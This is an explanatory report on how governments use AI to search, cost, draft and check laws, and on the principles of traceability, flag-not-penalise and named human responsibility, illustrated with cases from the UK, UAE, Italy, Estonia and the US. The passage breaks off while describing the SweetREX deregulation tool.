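# Government use of AI to analyse and draft laws: tracing outputs to their legal basis and keeping officials responsible

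## How governments use AI on laws, and the three rules meant to govern it

Governments in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search existing laws for gaps and contradictions, estimate what a new rule will cost, write bills and regulations, and identify people and firms that may be breaking the law. Many of these governments have adopted the same three rules for such systems: every output must point to the legal provision it is based on, the system may flag a problem but not impose a penalty, and a named human stays responsible for the decision.

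Parliaments have been slow to adopt AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, surveyed 115 parliaments and chambers for a 2024 report. It found that 29% used AI, most often to transcribe debates, and 3% used it to draft bills or manage amendments. In *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) argues that use is likely to rise further, because 27% of those surveyed said they planned to use AI in lawmaking. Ministries and regulators have moved faster, but mainly in running services and checking compliance. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of government practice by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, describes the use of AI in designing rules as still at an early stage.

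### Statutes, regulations and decisions

A statute is a law that a parliament passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a ministry or agency makes under a power that a statute gives it. An administrative decision, such as a fine, a permit or the refusal of a benefit, changes the rights or duties of a particular person.

The legal basis of a rule or decision is the provision that authorises a public body to make it. Suppose a Food Act allows the health minister to make regulations on how restaurants store food, and allows inspectors to fine restaurants that break them. The minister makes a regulation that fridges must stay below 8 degrees. An inspector finds a café's fridge at 12 degrees and fines the owner. The fine rests on the regulation and the Act, the regulation rests on the Act, and the Act rests on the constitution, which gives parliament its power to legislate.

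The requirement matters most for regulations, because ministries make them with little debate. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies the UK Parliament, complained that one recent bill would let ministers make statutory instruments, the form most British regulations take, with limited scrutiny and no chance for Parliament to amend them. A ministry can make law quickly, but only within the limits that parliament set. If the minister in the example used the Food Act to regulate menu prices, a court could strike down the regulation, which would also invalidate any fine under it.

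The duty to give reasons legally requires a public body to state the grounds for its decision, so that the person affected can challenge it and a court can review it. German law imposes this duty on most written administrative decisions, while English courts recognise no general duty but find one under particular statutes or in particular circumstances. The café owner will want to know why she has to pay, and adequate reasons would name the regulation, the temperature and the date of the visit.

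The Food Act also says that inspectors *may* fine, so the inspector could lawfully have given a warning instead, perhaps because the fridge had broken down that morning. This freedom to choose between lawful outcomes is called discretion. Officials have to actually use their discretion, and use it for the purpose of the statute. An inspector who fines every restaurant on a list without considering each case may be acting unlawfully, even if every fridge was too warm.

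### Where AI comes into the work

Of the ways governments use AI on laws, searching existing law has the largest reported figures. In 2026 the UK government built a tool to find every duty to consult in the statute book, which comprises all statutes and instruments in force. The tool uses large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to requests. It also records which department is responsible for each duty and when the duty applies, according to a minister's written answer in *Government Departments* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. A pilot on ten pieces of legislation found 131 duties, the minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Public Consultation* (2026). By September the count had reached about 7,000, according to the UK government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*.

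The Attorney General, Lord Hermer, told Parliament in June that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful or unnecessary (his answer is also on Parallel Parliament). The tool therefore cannot support that press release's claim that the 7,000 duties are evidence of a system clogged with process. Hermer reported "very high accuracy" in a test on a small data set but gave no figure.

Lex, another British system, is a general search service for UK law. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built it, lists Lex as live in *Building better government*, with 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases. Users can connect it to an AI assistant and ask questions in ordinary English. But on the page for the public version, the team calls Lex an experimental service and says nobody should build a working system on it. The team also warns there that a language model transcribed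 some of the older Acts and that nobody has independently verified the transcriptions.

Once officials have a proposal, they have to estimate what it will cost people to comply. The federal government told the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that Germany's official figures come from a database at the Federal Statistical Office and from the standard cost model. The model essentially multiplies the cost of each task a law requires by the number of times people must perform it. The Office is developing a machine-learning system, which learns patterns from past examples, to do part of this work. The system first identifies the passages of a draft that affect costs, then predicts whether those costs will be low or high. AI also produces the estimate if the predicted costs are low, while staff work it out by hand if they are high. The OECD lists unsolved problems with data quality, the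 language of German legal texts and explaining the variables the system uses. The arrangement is meant to direct staff effort to the expensive rules, but an expensive provision wrongly predicted to be cheap would get no manual estimate.

Drafting attracts the most attention, but few governments let AI write laws from scratch. Early exceptions include a resolution that California's legislature drafted with AI in 2023 and a Costa Rican bill on AI that ChatGPT helped to write, according to the OECD. A minister said in May 2026 that British officials most commonly use AI to check and criticise drafts that people have written, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

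New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's statutes, ran a proof of concept to test whether a language model could write a first version of the explanatory note to an amendment bill. The note explains in plainer terms what each clause is for. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws* says writing one is laborious because the drafter has to work through every change against the existing Act. *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, published by the trial's supplier, Catalyst, reports that the output saved too little work to be worthwhile when the Office submitted whole bills. It also reports that instructions with stricter guidelines helped on simple amendments, and that handling each clause separately made the method usable on any type of legislation. A drafter was to review whatever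 the model produced.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibusters. Senators there once faced millions of amendments to a single bill. Three Italian scholars, Bonomi, Lupo and Piccirilli, revisited that case and tested two commercial models on committee chairs' routine work: checking an amendment's form and content, putting votes in order, and explaining the result. They concluded that the models could help significantly if parliaments introduced them with care. Bar-Siman-Tov points out that the same models also make it much easier to write amendments in huge numbers.

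Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a broader programme, Ulysses, which analyses and classifies legislative material. In February 2026 the Chamber was adding an internal chat service and making it easier for staff to use outside models such as Claude and Gemini. Ministries also receive large amounts of text when they consult the public. The UK's tool for sorting these replies into themes, Consult, is being tested, and its use is spreading across the civil service.

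AI can also check a bill before the vote. Italy's lower house has backed a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which compares bills with the official drafting standards and summarises committee amendments. Estonia's prime minister has urged his own parliament to adopt a similar tool, after a drafting error exempted online casinos from part of their tax. Ukraine is testing a check on the effects of government decisions, with a table that shows whether each one benefits the state, an industrial group or a particular business, and whether it is good, neutral or bad for citizens. The ministry in charge does not yet consider the results fully reliable, according to 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок*.

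Agencies use AI to look for breaches of laws already in force. Denmark's Safety Technology Authority developed SAFE, a tool that searches online shops in 16 European countries for dangerous products. It compares images and text with entries in the EU's product alert system, and the authority can then warn its counterparts abroad. In Israel, more than 23,000 non-profits a year need a certificate of proper management, without which their donors cannot claim tax refunds. Since 2024 an AI system has checked the applications and flagged signs of corruption or mismanagement. The average response time fell from 45 days to one hour.

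In the Israeli case, applications that the system flags go to a supervisor. A flag is an output that marks a text, person or firm for attention and has no legal effect of its own. The OECD's *Regulatory design & delivery* describes human review as reserved for the flagged cases. If so, the other applications receive their certificates without a person judging them, which makes each of those certificates an automated decision. Few applicants will object to a quick approval, but the public has an interest in the applications that the system should have flagged.

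### How a language model arrives at a finding

A language model on its own answers from patterns in its training text, so it can cite a plausible section number for an Act that has no such section. A false statement like this, presented as fact, is called a hallucination. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *In the news* reports that lawyers in England and Wales have submitted invented cases to the courts after relying on AI searches, and that some of these cases have reached official judgments.

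The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system first fetches source texts and then answers from them, usually with citations. DSIT's *Parlex*, an official transparency record by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the steps for a tool that searched parliamentary debates and questions:

1. Each day the system collects new documents and converts their text into vectors, long lists of numbers. Passages with similar meanings receive similar numbers.
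2. A user types a question, and the system converts it in the same way.
3. A search algorithm finds the stored passages whose numbers lie closest to those of the question, and ranks them.
4. A language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives those passages along with details such as the user's role, and writes a summary that cites them.

The OECD describes Parlex as a tool for forecasting how members of parliament would react to a policy. In October 2025 the government rejected that description and called Parlex a search and analysis tool, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025). Parlex reached more than 700 active users. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had closed Parlex and several other pilots, and that newer commercial products had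 overtaken some of them.

The same four steps can produce a legal finding. For example, section 12 of the draft food regulation might make restaurants pay 200 euros for each inspection, and an official might ask whether the section has a statutory basis. The system fetches the provisions closest in meaning to the question, which are the Food Act's sections on storage and on fines. Neither mentions fees. The model then writes "This section has no statutory basis" and gives genuine citations to both Food Act sections.

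The finding may still be wrong, because the system has established only that none of the passages it fetched allows the fee. The power to charge it might be in a general Act on public charges, under wording such as "recover reasonable costs", and the search might have ranked that provision too low to pass on. No citation can show that a provision does not exist, so citations cannot prove a report of a missing legal basis. Nor can they prove a report of a regulatory gap, a situation that the law was meant to cover, or should cover, but for which no provision applies. Coverage matters for the same reason. Parlex held debates only from 2020 onwards, so a search that found no ministerial statement on a subject could not rule out one from 2019. The department's own list of risks includes searches that miss relevant material and summaries that are inaccurate or omit crucial context.

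For a rule-based program, lawyers would first draw up a table of every power to make regulations and the subjects it covers, and label each section of the draft by subject. The program would look up "fee" under the Food Act, find no entry, and report that. The same input always gives the same result, and anyone can read the rule that produced it. But people have to build the table and keep it up to date, and the program can't handle a subject they did not foresee. Araszkiewicz and Florczak-Wątor, two Polish legal scholars whom Bar-Siman-Tov cites, similarly say that rule-based systems are easier to interpret but work poorly on messy real-world material, while systems that learn from data adapt well but are often opaque.

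Some governments write legal rules from the outset in a form that computers can execute, a practice called rules as code. This approach can be combined with language models. PolicyEngine, for example, uses rules in digital form to calculate how a policy change would affect households and public budgets, and has added ChatGPT to explain the results.

### The three rules and the harms behind them

Governments word the rules differently. One of the fuller versions is in a feasibility study by the consultancy d-fine on whether AI could help German ministries find provisions to simplify. The system would report only suspected cases, and staff would have to check every result and correct it if necessary. Results would have to be explainable and verifiable, and responsibility and the power to decide would stay entirely with the competent unit. The United Arab Emirates, whose programme is far more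 ambitious, also promises human decision-makers at every critical point.

*Every output must point to the legal provision it rests on.* Lawyers and engineers call this traceability, meaning that a reader can follow the output back to the provisions and facts that support it. The rule guards against reliance on law that does not exist, such as an invented section in a draft or a fine under a power that the agency never had. It also protects the duty to give reasons. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that it is often unclear why opaque systems produced a given result, and an official who does not know why the system singled out the café cannot explain it to the owner. The rule's value also depends on who can do the tracing. Parallel Parliament records that when a member of parliament asked for the list of 131 consultation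 duties from the British pilot, the minister replied that there were no plans to publish it. Without the list, people outside government cannot check the number against the statutes, as officials can.

*The system may flag a problem but not impose a penalty.* This rule is meant to stop an error from leading to punishment before anyone has looked at the case. The OECD warns that skewed data can lead agencies to target some groups improperly for enforcement. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. An automatic penalty would also remove discretion, because no official would hear an explanation such as the broken fridge.

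*A named human stays responsible for the decision.* Without this rule, an official could blame the software, the ministry could blame the supplier, and a person who was fined would have nobody to complain to. The rule secures accountability, the obligation of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. It usually comes with a promise of human oversight, which means arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or reject what the system produces. Naming a person for every decision doesn't guarantee oversight, because the ministry may give that person neither the time nor the information to disagree with the system's output.

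There are four main views on how much AI should do under these rules and whether the rules are enough. The view closest to the rules as governments state them is that AI should advise and officials should decide. Another is that AI should do most of the drafting and review. A third is that a program can apply a clear rule automatically, without an official in each case. The strictest is that officials must not delegate legal judgment to AI at all, even for advice. The disagreement is over four questions: whether a reader can trace an output to its legal basis, whether an AI's flag remains only advice once an office starts to act on it, whether the official who signs is actually making the decision, and who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision is wrong.

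## The view that AI should advise and officials decide

Most governments that use AI on their laws justify it in the same way. They say software should search, compare and suggest because it can process more law than any team of lawyers, but officials and legislators should decide because other people can question them, take them to court, dismiss them or vote them out.

The practical argument for having AI advise officials is the volume of text they must check. A new provision can contradict any provision already in force, and a statute book of 10,000 provisions contains about 50 million pairs to compare. No ministry has the staff for that, so its lawyers compare the provisions they remember or can find. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave volume as a main reason for its own programme. Its regulations had multiplied, repeated one another and sometimes overlapped, which made them extremely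 hard to monitor and update, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), a notice on the government's legislation portal. Volume is also a problem with public comments. The British government told Stokel-Walker that its Consult tool grouped more than 50,000 responses on water policy in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

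Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, compare a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact number. Nobody can hold a calculator responsible for a wrong sum, and they conclude that a named person must answer for any work a model has contributed to. Parliaments have a further reason to leave decisions to people, since their authority comes from elections. Allar Jõks, a former Estonian Chancellor of Justice, accepted AI as a support tool but said that if it started replacing members of parliament, people might ask whether the country needs 101 of them (ERR News, *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*).

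Another argument for this view is that a mistake does less harm in advice than in a decision. An official can reject a wrong suggestion and lose only a little time, whereas a wrong decision deprives somebody of money or a right. Suppose a tool flags 100 passages in a bill and 90 of them are harmless. At five minutes each, a lawyer needs a little over eight hours to find the ten real faults, which is worthwhile if one of them would have cost the treasury millions. Governments can therefore make good use of software that is often wrong, as long as it only advises.

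This works only if the lawyer actually rejects the 90. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when their own judgment or other evidence should lead them to reject it, which is called automation bias. Spending the eight hours also does nothing to catch an eleventh fault that the tool missed.

### The UAE's design

The UAE has the most ambitious plan built on this view. Its Cabinet approved the programme on 14 April 2025 and set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it, according to BSA Law's *Smart legislation with human oversight*. In January 2026 the government launched a white paper on the design at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's secretariat developed the paper with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, an AI company in the Emirati group G42, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*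 (2026). Both companies stand to gain if governments buy such systems. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* presents the white paper as a reference point for governments everywhere and links to the firm's own legal technology service.

At the centre is what the government calls a Unified Regulatory Digital Twin. A digital twin is a computer copy of a real system that changes as the original changes. This one would bring together all the country's legislation, regulations and case law, including those of its two financial free zones, the DIFC and ADGM. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the contents in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Applied to the restaurant fridges of the earlier example, the design would work roughly like this:

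1. The twin links the food regulation to the Food Act, to the judgments that apply it and to the inspection service.
2. It reports a conflict, for instance that the food regulation requires fridges below 8 degrees and a newer health regulation requires 5.
3. It drafts an amendment, within limits that officials have set in advance, and simulates the effect on restaurants.
4. Specialists review the draft, and human legislators approve and issue it.
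5. Once the amendment is in force, the system measures its results against chosen targets, such as cases of food poisoning. Policymakers then decide whether to issue guidance or adjust the text again.

The white paper's framework for human control, Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, defines AI as an assistant to legislators and keeps humans as the decision-makers at every critical point from data to decision. It is also meant to keep AI outputs consistent with the constitution and the legal system. In the fridge example, somebody would at least have to decide whether the conflict is real and which temperature is right. Choosing the data might matter as much, because a twin without the hospital records would never connect the rule with food poisoning. The government's public summary does not specify the critical points. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects audit trails, kill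 switches and permissions tied to each official's role, but that is her reading of what the principle implies. A separate procedure, the Regulatory Intelligence Innovation Loop, would govern how officials propose, evaluate, pilot and deploy new uses of AI.

Another principle in the paper is that legislative coherence and clarity come before "faster law". This makes sense, because a quick amendment to the food regulation could create two new conflicts with other rules. But officials mostly promote the programme for its speed. In 2025 the secretariat expected to cut the legislative cycle from months to weeks, and by November 2026 the target was a cycle up to 70% faster. Speed is compatible with coherence if the time is saved on searching and comparing, but not if it comes from the weeks in which ministries, companies and courts would have noticed a problem. A measure of coherence, such as the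 number of known conflicts still in force, would help to show which is happening.

The harder question is whether officials would also decide on enforcement. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the Cabinet's secretariat, said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Yet the 2025 presentation to officials included "immediately enforcing" laws through a direct connection to government databases, so that compliance would follow automatically. The white paper's twin is also linked to enforcement and the courts. If such a connection blocked the café's licence renewal as soon as a sensor recorded a warm fridge, the owner would suffer a penalty that no official had decided on, even though humans had approved and issued the regulations as promised.

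Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech in which Al Hammadi discussed a similar case, a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must be treated fairly, know which body is responsible and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision. These are safeguards for an automated decision, and most of them help only after it has been made. The UAE's government therefore holds that AI should advise and officials decide when laws are made, but accepts something closer to automatic application for routine services.

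### What the UAE has built so far

The main system is still in development. Al Hammadi said in the same speech that the government hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. That would be about two years after the Cabinet approved the programme. She described a system that uses AI agents to connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, finds gaps, and proposes drafts for specialists to review.

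The UAE had already updated 90% of its federal legislation by January 2026. Officials present this as groundwork for the AI programme, so it isn't evidence of what the programme can do. Other announcements concern related projects. The government launched an AI adviser for the Cabinet in September 2026 (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a platform called FedAI, which is meant to make the government faster and more efficient (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

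The UAE's commitment to human decision-makers also has little basis in law, resting on a policy paper and ministers' statements. The country created a single authority for AI, data and digital government in June 2026 but has no general AI statute, as Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* explains. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, which will make it harder to maintain any rule that requires a person at each step.

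### How other governments word the promise

Italy has put the principle into a statute. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions. A person must keep the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. Public bodies must also ensure that the people affected can learn how the system works and trace its use. This traceability is narrower than the kind governments promise for legal analysis. The café owner could find out that AI played a part in her fine, but she would depend on the ordinary duty to give reasons to learn which provision was behind it. The article concerns administrative decisions, so it does not cover the Italian parliament's use of its own tools for amendments.

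A draft presidential decree in Kyrgyzstan, now open for public comment, contains a Concept of Legal Policy for 2027–2030, according to 24.kg's *AI to help detect errors and corruption risks in Kyrgyzstan's legislation*. Under the concept, AI tools could look for contradictions between laws, drafting errors, differences between the Kyrgyz and Russian versions of a text, and common corruption risks. The government would first have to assess and pilot the tools. Authorised specialists would have to verify the results, and AI would not replace legal expertise or officials' responsibility.

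The same draft provides for a "legal calculator", which would show drafters whether their agency has the authority to adopt a document and whether it needs an impact assessment, a consultation or an expert review. A tool like this would check a regulation's legal basis before anyone writes it, and could have caught the restaurant inspection fee that the Food Act does not mention. It would matter even more if Kyrgyzstan lets ministries adopt regulations on their own again, which the government is also considering.

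Ukraine's digital ministry follows a principle it calls "the human is always in the chain". Officials take the final decision because the technology is still developing and can make mistakes, 24tv.ua reports. The ministry is testing AI on Cabinet decisions and wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive an AI briefing on every bill and Cabinet decision before final approval. The acting minister also raised the possibility of asking a model for a state budget that delivers 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. A minister who chose among such budgets would formally decide, but the model would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

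The Ukrainian test also shows a limit of the traceability rule. Its reports predict which businesses or groups will gain from a decision, and no legal provision can prove such a prediction. A reader would need the economic data and assumptions behind it. Ukraine has so far relied on voluntary measures for AI, and a working group of more than 100 people has started work on a law, according to sud.ua's *Украина планирует интегрировать ИИ в государственный сектор до 2030 года*.

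Russia's Justice Ministry relies on officials' existing legal liability. At a seminar on 20 November 2026, Vladimir Kochetkov, who heads the department that registers agencies' regulations, reminded government lawyers that the law makes officials responsible for their decisions, including those made with AI's help (RAPSI, *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения*, 2026). He also suggested that each employee could become a sort of minor boss of AI agents. The ministry is testing AI for the legal and anti-corruption review of agencies' regulations and is writing requirements for such tools.

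The most exact wording of this view comes from outside government, in the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency). Fourie and two colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa wrote them for policymakers in general. The three academics ask policymakers to check whatever a model produces against the original sources, and to assign one specific person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. Policymakers should also stay able to do the work without the model, and disclose how they used it, in more detail if it shaped the substance than if it only corrected the grammar. Fourie and colleagues disclosed that a language model had produced the first draft of their own summary table.

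| Text | Output points to its legal provision | AI may flag but not penalise | Named human responsible | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE white paper, January 2026 | Partly: outputs must be consistent with the constitution and the legal system | Unclear: AI assists legislators, but the digital twin has links to enforcement | Partly: humans decide at every critical point | No, a policy paper |
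| Italy, Article 14 of Law 132/2025 | Partly: people can trace the use of AI | Yes in effect: AI only supports the decision | Yes: the person who decides is solely responsible | Yes, a statute |
| Kyrgyzstan, draft concept for 2027–2030 | Partly: specialists verify results, and a separate tool checks the agency's authority | Not addressed: the tools review draft laws | Partly: officials stay responsible | Not yet, a draft |
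| Ukraine, test on Cabinet decisions | No: the reports predict effects | Not addressed: the tool reviews government decisions | Partly: a human takes the final decision | No, a ministry's principle |
| Russia, Justice Ministry statement, November 2026 | No | Not addressed | Yes: officials are liable for their decisions | The existing law binds; the speech does not |
| CRAFT principles | Partly: users verify output against original sources | Not addressed: the principles cover policymaking | Yes: a specific person for each decision | No, an academic text |

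All six keep responsibility with people, which is easy for a government to promise. The other two rules appear only in part. Italy's article is the only binding text written specifically for AI, and it does not cover the drafting of laws.

### An error in Estonia's gambling tax

A drafting error in Estonia shows what a flag can and cannot do. In December 2025 the parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a bill that lowered the gambling tax in yearly steps from 6% to 4%, with a rate of 5.5% for 2026. But the provision for 2026 applied the rate only to "skill games" and left out games of chance, the main business of an online casino. The wording for later years was correct, according to *Näpuviga seaduses tegi 2026. aastaks veebikasiinode tegevuse maksuvabaks*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR. When the law took effect on 1 January, online games of chance became tax-free.

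People found the error. Aivar Kokk, a member of the finance committee, told ERR about it. The committee's chair, Annely Akkermann, said that a lawyer at a gambling company had written to the committee, adding that everyone understood what parliament had meant. She said that she, the finance ministry's lawyers, the committee's staff and other members had all read the bill without noticing the error.

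The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, gave a different account. She said, according to ERR's *Pakosta*, that a parliamentary official had pointed out the error to the finance ministry, which then wrote it into the bill a second time. If she is right, someone flagged the error while it could still be fixed, but the warning had no effect.

ERR News reports that Luukas Ilves, a former senior official for digital policy, gave the law and its amendments to Claude and Gemini after the error had become public, and that both models found the inconsistency immediately. Stokel-Walker gives a different order of events, writing that an AI tool made by a member of the public flagged the problem. Ilves argued that lawmakers should be forbidden to work without AI. Within days he had published a prototype called Apsakaleidja, or "mistake finder", which took him a couple of hours to build. It collects every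 pending bill from the parliament's website and flags inconsistent terms, broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates, and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum.

Ilves's test suggests that a routine AI check would probably have caught this error, and such a check costs almost nothing. But he chose the text because he already knew it contained a mistake. A committee that ran the tool on every bill would also need to know how many false alarms to expect and how many errors the tool would miss. It could estimate both by running the tool on old bills, some with known errors and some without.

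The loss depended on how long the correction took. The finance ministry had forecast about €2 million a month from online gambling, according to ERR's *Korobeinik*, and the error lasted two months. That gives the €4 million in lost revenue that ERR News' *Expert* reports, although the forecast included skill games, which were still taxed. AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia’s AI ‘Fuckup Finder’* gives a much larger sum, close to what a full year without the tax would have cost. The ministry invited the companies to donate what they would have owed. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* reports that eight transfers brought in about €497,000, or €637,000 with the income tax on them, which is roughly a sixth of the estimated loss.

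Only parliament could repair the law. Estonia allows obvious errors in published laws to be corrected without a vote, but ERR's *Hussar hasartmängumaksu apsu järel* reports that the speaker, Lauri Hussar, said this one did not qualify. On 10 February the Riigikogu voted 52 to 1 to delete the word for "skill game". The change took effect on 1 March because the tax runs by calendar month, according to ERR's *Riigikogu võttis vastu kaughasartmänge taas maksustava seaduse*. By then the casinos and the ministry had agreed on what the law was supposed to say, and two AI models had produced the same reading. Supporters of the advisory view would accept the two-month delay so that only elected members can change a tax.

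The case is less encouraging about responsibility. The finance minister blamed parliament, while a senior official in his own ministry apologised for the mistake. The bill's sponsor, Tanel Tein, blamed the handling of four laws at once and said that nobody had reopened the faulty one after its first reading, as ERR's *Tein peab hasartmängumaksu vea tekke põhjuseks mitme seaduse korraga menetlemist* reports. Pakosta pointed out that members who propose a bill are formally responsible for it but cannot be held legally liable for proposing it or voting for it. Parliament's administration dismissed Piia Schultz, a committee adviser with no vote, for negligence and for speaking to the press, according to ERR News. She admitted a mistake in processing the text and planned to challenge the dismissal in court. If an official AI check had also missed the word, everyone involved could have blamed that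 too.

Pakosta recommended AI checks but thought the main problem was that people cannot read the bills. Estonian amendments are written as instructions to replace one word in one subsection, and even trained lawyers struggle to follow them. She wants each bill to show the full text before and after the change, with an explanation. That would help readers catch errors whether or not they use AI.

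### What counts as a check

Most of these texts require a person to check the AI's work, but few describe what that person has to do. The Kyrgyz draft, for example, requires specialists to "confirm" the results of an automated review, according to 24.kg's Russian-language report. If the tool reports a contradiction, they can confirm it by reading the two provisions. If the tool reports nothing, they have nothing to confirm, and the Estonian error was the kind of fault that nobody flagged. A stricter rule would have specialists review a sample of the bills that the tool had cleared.

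A thorough check can also use up the time that AI saves. Experts spent 22 hours on Consult's output, which is less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 responses. They must have checked the themes, or a sample, which may well be enough to learn what most people think about water companies but could easily miss an objection that only three engineers raised. The CRAFT principles call for verification against original sources, which would mean reading the responses. Governments that want the savings have to decide what a person may leave unread, and who is responsible if it contained an objection that was missed.

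Somebody must also have a duty to answer warnings. If an official had warned the finance ministry about the gambling tax, a rule requiring the ministry to reply in writing before the vote might have stopped the error. The same rule would be useful for warnings from software, since an official who ignores one currently leaves no record of the reason.

The word "responsible" also needs more detail. Italy's article works well for a fine, which one official usually signs. The CRAFT principles call for a single answerable person, but for a bill that could be the sponsor, a ministry drafter, a member of the committee staff or anyone in the majority that votes for it. That person would also need the right skills and the power to send a draft back. Kyrgyzstan's draft is the most concrete on skills, as it would require staff who help to draft laws to complete online courses and pass a final test.

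## The view that AI should do most of the drafting and review

Governments turned to AI because they had too little staff time, and thorough checks take up that time. Some officials and companies therefore want AI to read the whole rulebook, recommend what to delete and write the new text, while officials edit and approve the result. The best-documented attempts are American: a tool called SweetREX for deleting federal regulations, a plan to write transport rules with Google's Gemini model, and an AI review of all of Virginia's regulations.

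### The case for it

Supporters start with the number of US federal regulations, which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025, put at about 200,000. At an hour each, 100 lawyers would need a year to read them. Repealing a regulation takes more work than reading it, because an agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and justify its final decision in detail, just as it does when making one.

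Tanner Jones is a founder of Vulcan Technologies, the start-up that supplies Virginia's tool. He argues in Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) that every incentive makes rulebooks grow. New statutes require new regulations, agencies with more rules can ask for more staff and money, and courts defer to an agency's reading of the law. The last point no longer holds for federal regulations, because the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

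Jones sells a remedy for this problem, but organisations with no commercial interest describe a similar one. In a 2023 report, ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, said that reviews of old rules are critical but may consume significant resources. It suggested that AI could find outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. The National Academy of Public Administration adds that machine-readable rules would help agencies spot duplication.

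Outdated rules also cost people money. Jones gives the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine under a repealed rule when the current statute sets the fine at $200, so everyone who pays it loses $100 for no legal reason. The national figures are less convincing. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that DOGE's presentation put the cost of complying with federal regulations at $3.1 trillion a year, and the saving from deleting half of them at $1.5 trillion. The saving is about half the cost, which seems to assume that it doesn't matter which half the agencies delete. A saving in compliance costs also doesn't account for the accidents or frauds that the deleted rules had prevented.

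Slow rulemaking also does harm. ProPublica reports that writing and revising a complex federal regulation can take months and sometimes years. If a new braking standard would save 50 lives a year, a two-year delay would result in 100 preventable deaths. The argument should appeal to people who want more regulation as much as to those who want less.

Another argument is that staff can edit a draft faster than they can write one. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said a language model could help drafters get from a blank page to some initial text faster. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them. Senior staff already vet the interns' drafts and could vet a model's in the same way.

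The time saved by using AI for drafting depends on how much of the work is writing. If a regulation takes 24 months, six of them spent on drafting, AI that did 90% of the drafting would save a little over five months. The research, public comments and arguments between departments would take as long as before. Checking the AI's draft could also reduce that saving. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency must confirm for itself that a draft's reasoning is sound, which might take as much human judgment as an ordinary rule.

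Jones also makes a democratic argument, telling Route Fifty that voters elect leaders to carry out an agenda, but red tape blocks it and expensive consultancies and law firms end up doing the work. Vulcan says it bid a tenth of Deloitte's price for the Virginia contract. Jones concludes that elected leaders need faster tools, while those who want AI only to advise cite elections as a reason to keep people in charge. He also wants leaders to be able to get around "unelected bureaucrats", but those officials are the people who would know whether the tool had misread a statute.

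### SweetREX, step by step

DOGE presented SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The tool takes its name from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, obtained the slides and the instructions for reviewers through freedom of information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The released documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a process that runs from the first reading of a regulation to the final repeal:

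1. The system takes each section of a regulation and fetches the text of the statutes that the regulation names as its authority.
2. A language model compares the section with nine criteria, under instructions more than 8,000 words long.
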